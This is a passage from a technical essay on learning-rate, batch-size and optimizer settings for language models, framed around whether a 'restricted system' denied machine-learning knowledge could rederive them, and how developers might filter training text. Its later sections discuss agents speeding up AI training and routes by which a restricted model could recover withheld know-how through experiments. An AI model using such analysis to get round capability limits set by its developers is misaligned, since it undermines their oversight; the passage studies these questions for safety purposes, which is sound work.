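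Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trace muP's advantage to its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Their baseline uses a learning rate inversely proportional to width in every layer. muP differs from it in the embedding learning rate, the normalization learning rate, the initial output weights, and the scaling of attention scores. They trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations of these four differences at widths from 128 to 2,048. Raising the embedding learning rate alone made the baseline transfer about as well as muP, and lowering it in muP brought back the baseline's instabilities.

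They also dispute that weight decay is central to transfer. In their runs of 10,000 steps, weight decay made the loss at new widths easier to predict but raised the final loss. The most stable setups transferred without it, and adding it didn't fix unstable ones.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Every version that Kalra and Barkeshli tested lowers the hidden learning rate as 1/n, so their experiments can't show whether hidden layers need that rule. Their main runs also keep ηλ constant as the width grows, which is independent weight decay, so they don't test the standard weight decay that failed for Kosson and colleagues. Kosson and colleagues had already kept the input vectors' learning rate constant, as in the best combination from 2024. The two studies disagree about how alignment changes over time, but both reject the assumption that updates stay fully aligned.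 The main open question is whether long runs need weight decay for settings to transfer.

Short runs can't settle the effect of weight decay. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), weight decay hardly affected the best learning rate for models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. But these runs lasted 2,000 steps, and when the learning rate times the weight decay (ηλ) is 0.0001, weights take about 10,000 steps to lose most of their starting values. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) also found no significant benefit from weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps.

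Keeping ηλ constant may be wrong when larger models are also trained for longer. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained models on 20 tokens per weight, stronger weight decay made the large models more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. They leave open which scaling is right for such runs.

### A proof for linear networks

For several years, nobody had proved that the best learning rate under muP approaches a positive constant as the width grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves this for deep networks without activation functions, after any fixed number of gradient descent steps on squared error. Each step uses the full, fixed data set, and the first and last layers keep their starting weights to simplify the mathematics. With standard initialization, the best learning rate after the first step goes to zero as the width grows.

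After the first training step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, because η appears once in each of the L trained matrices. Under muP, the terms with η² and higher powers vanish as the width grows. The loss then becomes a parabola in η, and the learning rate that minimizes it doesn't depend on the width. For a single training example whose inputs have a mean square of 1, the minimum is at η = 1/L. At a finite width n, the best rate differs from this limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so making the network 16 times wider reduces the difference to a quarter.

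The theorem doesn't cover Adam or weight decay, and it holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it can't settle the dispute about long language-model training runs.

### Depth, experts and fitted rules

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider. *Tensor Programs V* reported that most settings transferred across depth in pre-norm transformers, but the evidence for this was only experimental. The best initial standard deviation didn't transfer well, and transfer across depth failed with post-norm.

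Later rules multiply the output of each residual branch by m^(−α), where m is the factor by which the depth grows. GPT-2's initialization corresponds to α = ½, which suits branches whose contributions are uncorrelated. If training aligns the contributions, their sum grows in proportion to depth, which suggests α = 1.

Zhou and colleagues used α = 1 in a large test of transfer on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They also adjusted weight decay and accounted for training length. They tuned a model with 2 billion weights, then used its settings to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

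Their alternative was to fit a formula to the best learning rates of four smaller models. With N weights and D training tokens, it gave a single rate for all layers, proportional to

N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35).

The models with the fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a cooldown, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 percent with the fitted rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 42.2 percent under muP. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8 and 40.6 percent.

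The fitted models kept a constant ratio of width to depth, so N grew roughly as the cube of the width n, and the learning rate fell roughly as n^(−2/3). That is slower than muP's 1/n for hidden layers, although the exponent also reflects depth.

Zhou and colleagues found almost no benefit from tuning each layer's learning rate separately. They suggest that newer designs have removed some of the problems muP was meant to solve. In their models, attention scores didn't grow with width under the standard initialization, but they did when the team computed the scores without query-key normalization. The lack of benefit also fits Kalra and Barkeshli's finding about the input vectors, because the fitted rate falls more slowly than 1/n and so slows that layer less than a 1/n rate would. The comparison covers one combination of transfer rules and one type of model, so muP may do better elsewhere.

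### Grading the rules

muP passes the first and third tests for a derivation. Its theory came before the tuning method, and it correctly predicted how learning rates should scale. The need for different rules in different layers follows from the number of terms each layer adds up, which anyone can read from the network's definition. This part is a conditional result.

The fourth test has a different result for the rest of the run. The claim that hidden layers need smaller relative updates throughout training depends on an alignment that soon disappears. The learning rate can still transfer because independent weight decay removes the unwanted scaling. Practitioners found this combination by experiment, so transfer over a long run is an empirical rule, even though a theory predicted it. The equilibrium formulas are conditional because they assume steps are roughly unrelated to the current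 weights. Zhou and colleagues' exponents are empirical.

A restricted system could derive the 1/n rule from the central limit theorem and the law of large numbers, which any statistics course covers. It would probably assume the rule holds for the entire run and leave λ unchanged. Short tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because weight decay takes thousands of steps to matter. Without the theory, the system could tune several small models and fit a power law to their best learning rates. This would take more compute than tuning one small model, but it requires only standard data analysis.

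## Batch size and the constants found by tuning

Large runs usually use larger batches than the small runs used to tune them, so that more processors can share each step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the learning rate has to change too. Goyal and colleagues multiplied both the batch size and the learning rate by 32 when they trained ResNet-50 in an hour, and a short calculation shows why this is reasonable.

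### How the learning rate follows the batch

Let G be the exact gradient and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. The average gradient over a batch of B examples is G plus noise with covariance Σ/B. We compare k steps of gradient descent on batches of B examples at learning rate η with one step on a batch of kB examples at learning rate η′, assuming that G and Σ hardly change over the k steps.

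| | Average movement | Covariance of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| k small steps | kηG | kη²Σ/B |
| One large step | η′G | η′²Σ/(kB) |

Both columns agree if η′ = kη, which is the linear scaling rule.

The rule is different for Adam because Adam divides by √v. Take one weight with gradient g and noise of variance σ²/B, and suppose the noise is much larger than g. Then √v is about σ/√B. On average, k steps with batch size B and learning rate η move the weight by kηg√B/σ, with variance kη². One step with batch size kB and learning rate η′ moves it by η′g√(kB)/σ on average, with variance η′². Both the mean and the variance match if η′ = √k·η. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues derived this square-root rule in 2022 from stochastic differential equations, which describe noisy motion in continuous time. To match Adam's running averages as well, the averages must cover the same number of examples as before,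 so 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ must also grow k-fold. Making the batch four times larger therefore doubles the learning rate and lowers a β₂ of 0.95 to 0.80.

Olmo 3 lists a "training temperature", the squared learning rate divided by the batch size, which the square-root rule keeps constant. When Ettinger and colleagues halved the batch for a second stage of training the 7-billion-weight model, they set the peak rate to 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ that the rule gives. For the 32-billion-weight model they doubled both the batch and the rate, following the linear rule instead.

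Both scaling rules are general results, since their derivations use only statistics and the optimizer's update formula. They hold as long as gradient noise dominates, which depends on the batch size.

### The batch size at which returns diminish

With the Hessian H, a step at learning rate η changes the loss on average by

−η‖G‖² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best learning rate is then

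η = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG),

where η_max is the best rate for an exact gradient. The expected decrease in the loss shrinks by the same factor. Sam McCandlish and colleagues published this argument in 2018. If B_noise is 1,000 examples, it gives:

| Batch size | Best learning rate, as a share of η_max | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
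|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |

Far below B_noise, the best learning rate is proportional to the batch size, as in the linear rule. Far above it, adding more examples to the batch helps little. The boundary between these two regimes is called the critical batch size.

McCandlish and colleagues avoided the Hessian by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, which simplifies B_noise to tr(Σ)/‖G‖². The simplified formula can be badly wrong. In the valley ½(100x² + y²), suppose the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and the weights are on the valley floor at (0, 0.1). The full formula gives a critical batch size of 10,100, but the simplified one gives 200 because it leaves out the extra loss that noise causes in the steep direction.

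Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. From a checkpoint (a saved state of a run), they started several branches with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule and trained each branch for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. For language models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the critical batch rose quickly from near zero during training and leveled off at about 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The simplified formula's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. The valley may be one reason, and the use of Adam another.

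The critical batch size grows during training, which suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it later. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 sequences per batch and doubling the batch size twice. After a further 50 billion tokens of learning-rate decay, the model's loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for a fixed batch of 1,024 and 2.551 for a fixed batch of 4,096. Compared with the small fixed batch, the growing batch took 43 percent fewer steps and the large fixed batch took 75 percent fewer. All three losses lie within the 0.01 that they had treated as noise, so the case for growing the batch is weaker than the saving in steps alone would suggest. On the answers to a set of test questions, the small fixed batch did best and the large one did worst.

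Others fit the critical batch size to the length of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from 2024, B = 22.9·D^0.47 for D training tokens, and sets the batch size 20 percent below B. The law gives a critical batch size of 3.4 million tokens for a run of 100 billion tokens and 36 million for a run of 15 trillion, though the longer run is far outside the range of that paper's runs.

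*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team chose a batch size for a run of that length. The team started with 67 million tokens, close to what DeepSeek-V3 had used for a similar amount of data. They then scaled this down for three small models and compared each batch with one about half its size, tuning the learning rate for both. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 3 to 5 percent, but changed the loss on new data by only −1.1, +0.1 and −0.4 percent. The team settled on 34 million tokens. The value of the critical batch size is known only from experiment, although its existence is a general result.

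### The constants of four runs

The table compares the 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model with three other runs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model. *Delta-Matching* (2026) uses its run to study 8-bit arithmetic, and *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses its run to study corrupted text.

| Run | β₁, β₂ | ε | Weight decay | Clipping | Warmup | Cooldown |
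|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 7B | 0.9, 0.95 | – | 0.06 | 1.0 | 3,000 steps (0.3%) | about 5% of all tokens, in a second stage, to a tenth of the peak |
| Index SLM | 0.9, 0.95 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.0 | 100 steps | last 400 billion tokens, to 1% of the peak |
| Delta-Matching | 0.9, 0.95 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.0 | 952 steps (3.3%) | last 20%, to zero |
| Noisy-data study | 0.9, 0.95 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 2,000 steps (10%) | cosine after warmup, to a tenth of the peak |

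Nobody has derived the averaging constants β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. *GradPower* (2025) takes both from Meta's LLaMA, along with weight decay and clipping. The noisy-data study used batches of 0.26 million tokens and K2-Horizon used 20 million, so by the argument above they should use different values of β₂. That argument can't hold over the entire range, though, since 1 − β₂ would have to exceed 1. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (Li, Fan and Li, 2026) extends Orvieto and Gower's account of Adam with β₁ = β₂ to Muon, but that account doesn't determine the value the two constants share.

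Teams also copy **epsilon** (ε) from defaults and earlier models. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses 10⁻⁸ because it is PyTorch's default, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses 10⁻⁵ because an earlier model, OLMo-1B, did. Epsilon has an upper limit because it shortens Adam's steps unless it is small compared with a typical gradient entry. If the gradient of a billion weights has length 0.1, a typical entry is 3 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 10⁻⁵ would then cut the steps to about a quarter of their intended length, while 10⁻⁸ would hardly change them. The limit falls as models grow because the typical entry gets smaller.

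**Weight decay.** The range from 0.1 to 0.0001 may partly reflect the difference between standard and independent weight decay. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a change to the weights fades to about 37 percent after 1/(ηλ) steps. The K2-Horizon team fitted λ so that this time, as a share of the run, falls with the square root of the number of tokens per weight. The same λ of 0.06 therefore gives 5 percent of the run for the 7-billion-weight model and 10 percent for the 32-billion-weight model, which has half the learning rate. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that teams also often exempt the input vectors and normalization scales from decay, which a single number in a table doesn't show.

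**Clipping, warmup and cooldown.** The clipping threshold of 1.0 was copied from earlier work in every row, and clipping seldom changes a step. In *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, it changed 1.5 percent of the steps in the first phase of training and 0.5 percent in the second. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) borrows the rule that warmup lasts for as many tokens as the model has weights. Theory supports a cooldown, but not the popular choice of giving it 20 percent of training.

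### What a wrong value costs

*M+Adam* (2026) reports how changing AdamW's settings affected the loss of a small language model. The experiments on β₁ used β₂ = 0.95 and the others used β₂ = 0.98 unless the table gives a different value.

| Setting | From | To | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.004 | 0.008 | +0.003 |
| Learning rate | 0.004 | 0.016 | +0.057 |
| β₁ | 0.87 | 0.90 | +0.017 |
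| β₁ | 0.87 | 0.98 | +0.201 |
| β₂ | 0.98 | 0.95 | +0.011 |
| β₂ | 0.98 | 0.90 | +0.071 |
| ε | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | none |
| Clipping | at 1.0 | off | −0.001 |
| Warmup | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | −0.004 |

Using the usual 0.9 and 0.95 instead of 0.87 and 0.98 raised the loss by 0.028. In the runs of Schaipp and colleagues, lowering the loss by 0.01 took 6 to 7 percent more training, so making up 0.028 would take very roughly a fifth more. Retuning the learning rate might have reduced the difference.

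Zhou and colleagues found that the loss is close to a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, so the best rate is easy to estimate from a few runs. The parabola through the three losses above (at 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016) has its minimum near 0.0054. On that curve, a rate that is off by a factor of 2 raises the loss by 0.025. A factor of 4 raises it by 0.10, which is about as much as nearly doubling the training would lower it. This is consistent with the result of Wen, Hall and colleagues, who doubled AdamW's speed by correcting only the learning rate.

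The loss before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) may also be the wrong thing to tune for. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better for the same amount of forgetting. On one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights and at 10 tokens per weight for models with 600 million.

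### Why tuning one setting at a time is slow

The learning rate η depends on the batch size, the averaging constants depend on both, and weight decay λ acts through its product with the learning rate. If the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the product ηλ as to the ratio η/λ, it forms a narrow valley at 45 degrees to the axes on logarithmic scales. Tuning η with λ fixed, then λ with η fixed, removes only about 4 percent of the remaining error in each round. On a coarse grid of values, the search stops even sooner, because it reaches a point where changing either setting alone raises the loss, although changing both together would lower it.

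Fitted rules have the same problem, since each holds only under the conditions its developers tested. *K2-Horizon*'s team found that the best learning rate for a model with N weights falls as N^(−0.5). In Zhou and colleagues' formula, it falls as N^(−0.22) when the number of training tokens is fixed. The K2-Horizon tests kept the number of tokens per weight fixed, so larger models trained on more tokens. Under that condition, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives N^(−0.57), which is close to the team's result. But the team then applied its rule to models that all trained on 22 trillion tokens. It lowered the rate by a factor of 2.7 between the 3.7-billion-weight model and the 32-billion-weight one. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, the factor would have been 1.6.

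### Loss spikes

Even a well-tuned run can go wrong when the loss suddenly jumps. *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, defines a spike as a loss more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint after wide spikes, but not after narrow ones, which pass by themselves.

In *K2-Horizon*, the software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a monitor read the recent losses every half hour. The loss was normally about 0.9. If it was above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 on one of them, the monitor restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the loss rose. Monitoring the gradient norm instead would have helped little, because it changed noticeably only in the last ten steps before a spike. The largest model had to be rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times.

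Other teams have changed the data or the learning rate. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that set off the spike, while Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate before restarting. The Ling team, in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), skips the update, mixes the data into later batches and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

Skipping data makes sense only if the data cause the instability. Corrupted text can make training diverge, and the noisy-data study found this more likely when noise was inserted between the words than when it replaced them. But the number of spikes doesn't depend only on the data. Two K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 and 36 billion weights, were trained on the same batches in the same order at the same learning rate, and they had 226 and 33 spikes respectively. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*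 (2026), skipping every batch with an extreme loss only delayed the spikes, which suggests that the weights and the optimizer's averages cause them.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes loss spikes to v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. While gradients are small, v decays and the steps get longer, until they pass the stability limit of 2 divided by the rescaled sharpness. If β₂ is high, v then rises too slowly when the gradients grow. If a gradient is suddenly ten times its usual size, √v rises by 5 percent with β₂ = 0.999 and by 144 percent with β₂ = 0.95. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes rarer in a model with 187 million weights. This gives a post-hoc reason for choosing a value well below 0.999, though not for 0.95 in particular.

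Spikes may never appear in tests on small models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports none in models with fewer than 10 layers. In deeper models, a much lower learning rate prevented spikes but led to a higher final loss.

How far to go back after a loss spike remains a matter of judgment. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of K2-Horizon's largest model jumped from 0.9 to 18. Most restarts from step 199,500 spiked again at almost the same step, and only a restart from step 196,000 got past it. About a thousand steps later, the monitor restarted the run from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback of another 500 steps ended the loop. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, so that they would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back.

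## Whether a system without the know-how could recover it

A restricted system has two ways to recover a setting that its developers withheld. It can derive the setting from the mathematics it still has, or it can train networks and see what works.

Derivation gives the form of a rule more often than its numbers, because most formulas contain quantities that have to be measured on a real network, such as the largest curvature. The learning rate of gradient descent and the clipping threshold both require measurement, since multiplying the loss by a constant changes their best values. Constants that depend only on the network's definition, such as the 2 in the initialization rule for ReLU, can be derived without measurement.

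Experiments can supply the numbers too, and running them takes little knowledge. The system needs some data, a program that computes the loss and its gradient (which takes only the chain rule), and enough computing power for many runs. More computing power can also help it correct some wrong conclusions. For example, if it rejected warmup because the first few hundred steps went better without it, it could correct the mistake by finishing the runs.

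### A search over programs

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for an update rule. Each candidate was a short program that took the weights, the gradient and the scheduled learning rate and returned a change to the weights. It could store two arrays between steps, as AdamW does. Each line applied one of 45 common mathematical functions, and the number of lines was unlimited.

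AdamW takes nine lines in this language. With ten variables to choose from and two inputs per line, there are nearly 10³³ programs of that length. Chen and colleagues first tried more than 2 million random programs on a small task, and the best performed much worse than AdamW.

An evolutionary search then started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step, it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, changed a line in the copy and discarded the oldest program in the population. Testing a program took up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2, a Google chip for training networks. One search used 100 chips for three days and tested 20,000 to 30,000 programs. The searches took about 3,000 chip-days in total.

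Past a certain point, programs kept improving on a small task while getting worse on a larger one. This happened early in half of 50 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large.

The program they selected included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful. They removed these by hand and called the result Lion:

u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)
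w ← w − η(u + λw)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Lion's defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Like Signum, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, apart from weight decay, but it gives the newest gradient more influence on the step than on the running average. Suppose the running average m is −0.02 and the new gradient g is 0.3. The blend inside the sign function is 0.012, so the step follows the new gradient, while m changes only to −0.0168.

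The search didn't fully determine the constants. Two constants in the evolved program, 0.899 and 1.109, multiply to give β₂ = 0.997. Chen and colleagues rounded them to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99 and shortens the average's memory from about 330 steps to 100. The search did better on weight decay, where its value of 0.46 is fairly close to the 0.6 that Wen, Hall and colleagues found best.

### Theory and benchmarks for Lion

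The theory of Lion came after the search. If no weight is larger than 1/λ in size, then after the next step no weight can be larger than

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ,

so the weights never leave this range. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion converges to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a minimum within the range. The number of steps grows with the required accuracy as it does for stochastic gradient descent, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Lion. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies a similar analysis to Muon, where the limit is on the spectral norm of each matrix. These are post-hoc explanations, and Lion is an empirical rule that a machine found.

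Lion's advantage depends on the task. In the original tests, it raised the ImageNet accuracy of the image transformer ViT-B from 75.5 to 77.4 percent, but ResNet-50 gained only 0.1 points. On language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, it reached the same perplexity as Adafactor, a relative of Adam that saves memory. In the benchmark by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Lion was about as fast as tuned AdamW. Lion needs only one stored array, while AdamW needs two.

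This search is a flawed model of a restricted system because it started from AdamW. But a restricted system would know momentum, which differs from Signum by one operation, and Signum came close to Adam's performance in Orvieto and Gower's runs. A search that started from momentum might therefore succeed without AdamW. It would still need a learning-rate schedule and suitable test networks, which Chen and colleagues supplied from their knowledge of the field.

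### Learned optimizers and ordinary tuning

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the update rule with a small neural network. Its inputs include Adam's two running averages, the loss and the fraction of the run completed. They trained this optimizer by using slightly different versions of it to train many small networks, then shifting it towards the versions that gave a lower final loss. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months.

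The resulting optimizer showed signs of both warmup and decay, although Metz and colleagues had programmed neither. This is the best evidence that a system could recover the shape of the schedule without being told it. Judging each version by complete training runs probably helped.

VeLO did less well outside the range of its training, falling behind tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than untuned Adafactor. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with common optimizers at their default settings on four standard tasks, and VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, although VeLO did best on new images.

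Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must enter the planned number of steps. On one task, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when they entered three quarters of the available steps, and on another only when they entered all of them.

Ordinary tuning takes much less compute than either search. As a baseline, Metz and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of settings for a variant of AdamW on each of 83 small tasks. Each run took less than an hour on one chip. VeLO beat the best of the 1,000 on more than 85 percent of these tasks, which resembled those it had been trained on.

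| Search | What it varied | Networks trained | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate tuning | one setting | 15 per task | under 15 per task |
| Full tuning | six or so settings | 1,000 per task | under 1,000 per task |
| Lion | the update rule | 20,000 to 30,000 per search | about 72,000 in total |
| VeLO | the weights of a learned optimizer | 10,000 to 40,000 per update | about 3 million in total |

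The chips differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

Without prior knowledge, one would expect to need about a thousand trials. Suppose four settings matter and acceptable values cover a quarter of the range searched for each. One random trial in 256 then gets all four right, and about 765 trials give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Know-how reduces this number. Metz and colleagues also tested a fixed list of ten combinations, compiled in earlier work from results on many tasks. Trying those ten worked much better than tuning only the learning rate.

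### AI agents on training tasks

An AI agent can choose its experiments by reasoning about earlier results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first set a record. In each of 19 tasks, the agent received the code for one record and had to match the improvement that people made in the next. If people had reduced the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it recovered half the improvement.

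The experiment tested four language models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 6,840 agent runs that averaged about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the improvement on average. Given pseudocode for the change, o3-mini recovered about 40 percent, and when it was also given longer descriptions, it reached 46 percent in the best setup.

Two smaller experiments are closer to a restricted system's situation. The first involved a record that relied on a software module released in August 2024, possibly after the models' training text ended. With the module's documentation added to their instructions, the agents scored slightly lower. In the second, o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code, as a restricted system would, instead of on the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, 20 percent of the second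 and none of the third.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it warns that they depend on how much the starting code can be improved and don't represent real-world training speedups.

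The time a run takes is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Better optimization settings reduce the first, and faster code reduces the second. The NanoGPT records use both approaches, since Muon reduces the number of steps and lower numerical precision shortens each one. Anthropic's test mainly measures faster code, so it is weak evidence of whether Claude could work out a better optimizer or schedule. A restricted system that kept ordinary computer science would also keep much of the skill of speeding up code, and could use it to run more experiments. If it made its code ten times faster, it could do 1,000 runs with the compute previously needed for 100.

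Anthropic also reports a more open-ended project in which agents designed their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and the computing cost about $18,000. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

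### What the agents already knew

All these agents learned from text that includes the machine-learning literature, so their success doesn't show what a system without that knowledge would do. An agent that sets β₂ to 0.95 may be reproducing a value from that text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models' training data may have included the record-setting code.

Cutting off an agent's access to papers doesn't solve this. *IdeaScientist* (2026) lets its agents look up only papers from before January 1, 2026, but warns that nobody can fully control what the models' weights already contain. *InquiTree* (2026) instead tested research agents on papers that appeared after their training text ended, and the agents faltered. This suggests that memory had helped them with older papers, although the newer ones may also have been harder. Even this test withholds only the latest results, so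 a model that has to reproduce a new optimizer will still have been trained on text about Adam, normalization and warmup.

### The missing experiment

A proper test needs a language model trained without the knowledge in question. Researchers have built models of this kind for other purposes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text and tests it with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If its answers show knowledge of events after its cutoff, the training data must include later text. *SciTBERT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025 on papers, patents and web text from no later than that year. These models represent text and can't write programs or proofs, but they show that researchers can assemble a dated scientific corpus.

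In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained language models on data about materials and gene regulation, then tested whether the models could produce chemical formulas and DNA changes discovered after their knowledge cutoffs. Models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. Removing a field from the training text could change that share, and so make a model worse at discovery in general.

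None of these studies tests optimizers, and it is unclear whether any other study has. To settle the question, researchers would train three language models that differ only in their training text. The first would get the full corpus, the second would get everything except text about machine learning, and the third would lose an equal amount of text from other technical fields, to show how much harm comes from losing text of any kind. The researchers would then check whether any machine learning text had been missed in the filtering, for example by asking each model to complete Adam's formula.

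Next, each model would receive code that computes the loss and gradient of a small transformer. The researchers would have to remove the optimizers from the software library, since their default values would reveal part of the recipe. Each model would first write a complete recipe without running anything, to test whether it can derive one. It would then get 10, 100 and 1,000 training runs to improve the recipe. The score would be the loss of a network 100 times as large trained with that recipe, because recipes that work on small networks often fail on large ones. Comparing the scores with those from a random search with the same number of runs would show how much the models' reasoning adds.

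The result would show how much computing the know-how saves. If the model without knowledge of machine learning needed 1,000 runs to match the full model's results with 10, withholding that knowledge would work well as long as the developers also limited the system's access to computing. If it needed only 20 runs, withholding the knowledge would achieve very little.

The main obstacle is the cost of training. A weak model would fail regardless of its training text, so the test needs a capable model, which requires a full-scale training run for each version of the text. A cheaper test could check whether a model can recover a single invention, such as Muon, using a model whose training text ends before Muon appeared. But that text would still cover the rest of machine learning, and the researchers would also have to remove the earlier derivations by Carlson and by Bernstein and Newhouse.

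## Deciding which texts a restricted system keeps

The developers of a restricted system can use these grades to sort its training text. They can keep general results, but they should remove empirical rules and any account of the runs that produced them. They need to split conditional results. For gradient clipping, they would keep the proof that long steps are unsafe where curvature grows with the gradient, and remove the measurements showing that language models have this kind of curvature.

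Removing general results too would gain little, because the system could derive many of them again, and it would damage the mathematics the system is supposed to keep. Many texts are hard to sort because they combine a general method with a report that it works on neural networks. For example, the corpus should include momentum without the advice to set β to 0.9 for a transformer. Some premises, such as the definition of a ReLU network, are so easy to come up with that withholding them achieves almost nothing.

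In practice, the developers could proceed as follows:

1. Remove any passage that reports what happened when someone trained a network, or that gives settings for doing so.
2. Remove facts about trained networks wherever they appear, including as assumptions in a proof.
3. Keep the remaining mathematics if it would interest a reader who had never heard of neural networks.
4. If too little remains to make sense, remove the whole document.

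### Filtering by venue, subject or passage

The simplest filter selects texts by where they appeared. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* suggests dropping the main alignment forums and all machine-learning preprints. Its author calls this "the sledgehammer approach" and guesses that it would catch about 80 percent of the unwanted material. This filter takes almost no judgment to apply, but it removes AdaGrad's regret bound because it appeared in a machine-learning journal, even though the bound uses no facts about networks. It also misses Muon's coefficients, which Jordan and colleagues published in a blog post, and the default settings in PyTorch's code. Since training settings often circulate in posts, code and company reports, the 20 percent that the filter misses could contain most of them.

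A subject filter scores each document, usually with a list of keywords, a small classifier or both. It can find machine-learning text wherever it appeared, but it must keep or remove whole documents. If a paper contains both a theorem and a table of settings, the filter keeps or removes both, even though only one should be kept. Short passages can matter, too. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

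Their own filter scores each token, then either replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder or leaves them visible without training the model to predict them. Leaving them visible keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from reading them. Only a filter that works on passages or tokens can separate a theorem from the experiments that follow it. Even with the experiments removed, the choice of what to prove can reveal what practitioners found useful.

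### Five documents

The table shows what each kind of filter would probably do with five typical documents.

| Document | By venue | By subject | By passage |
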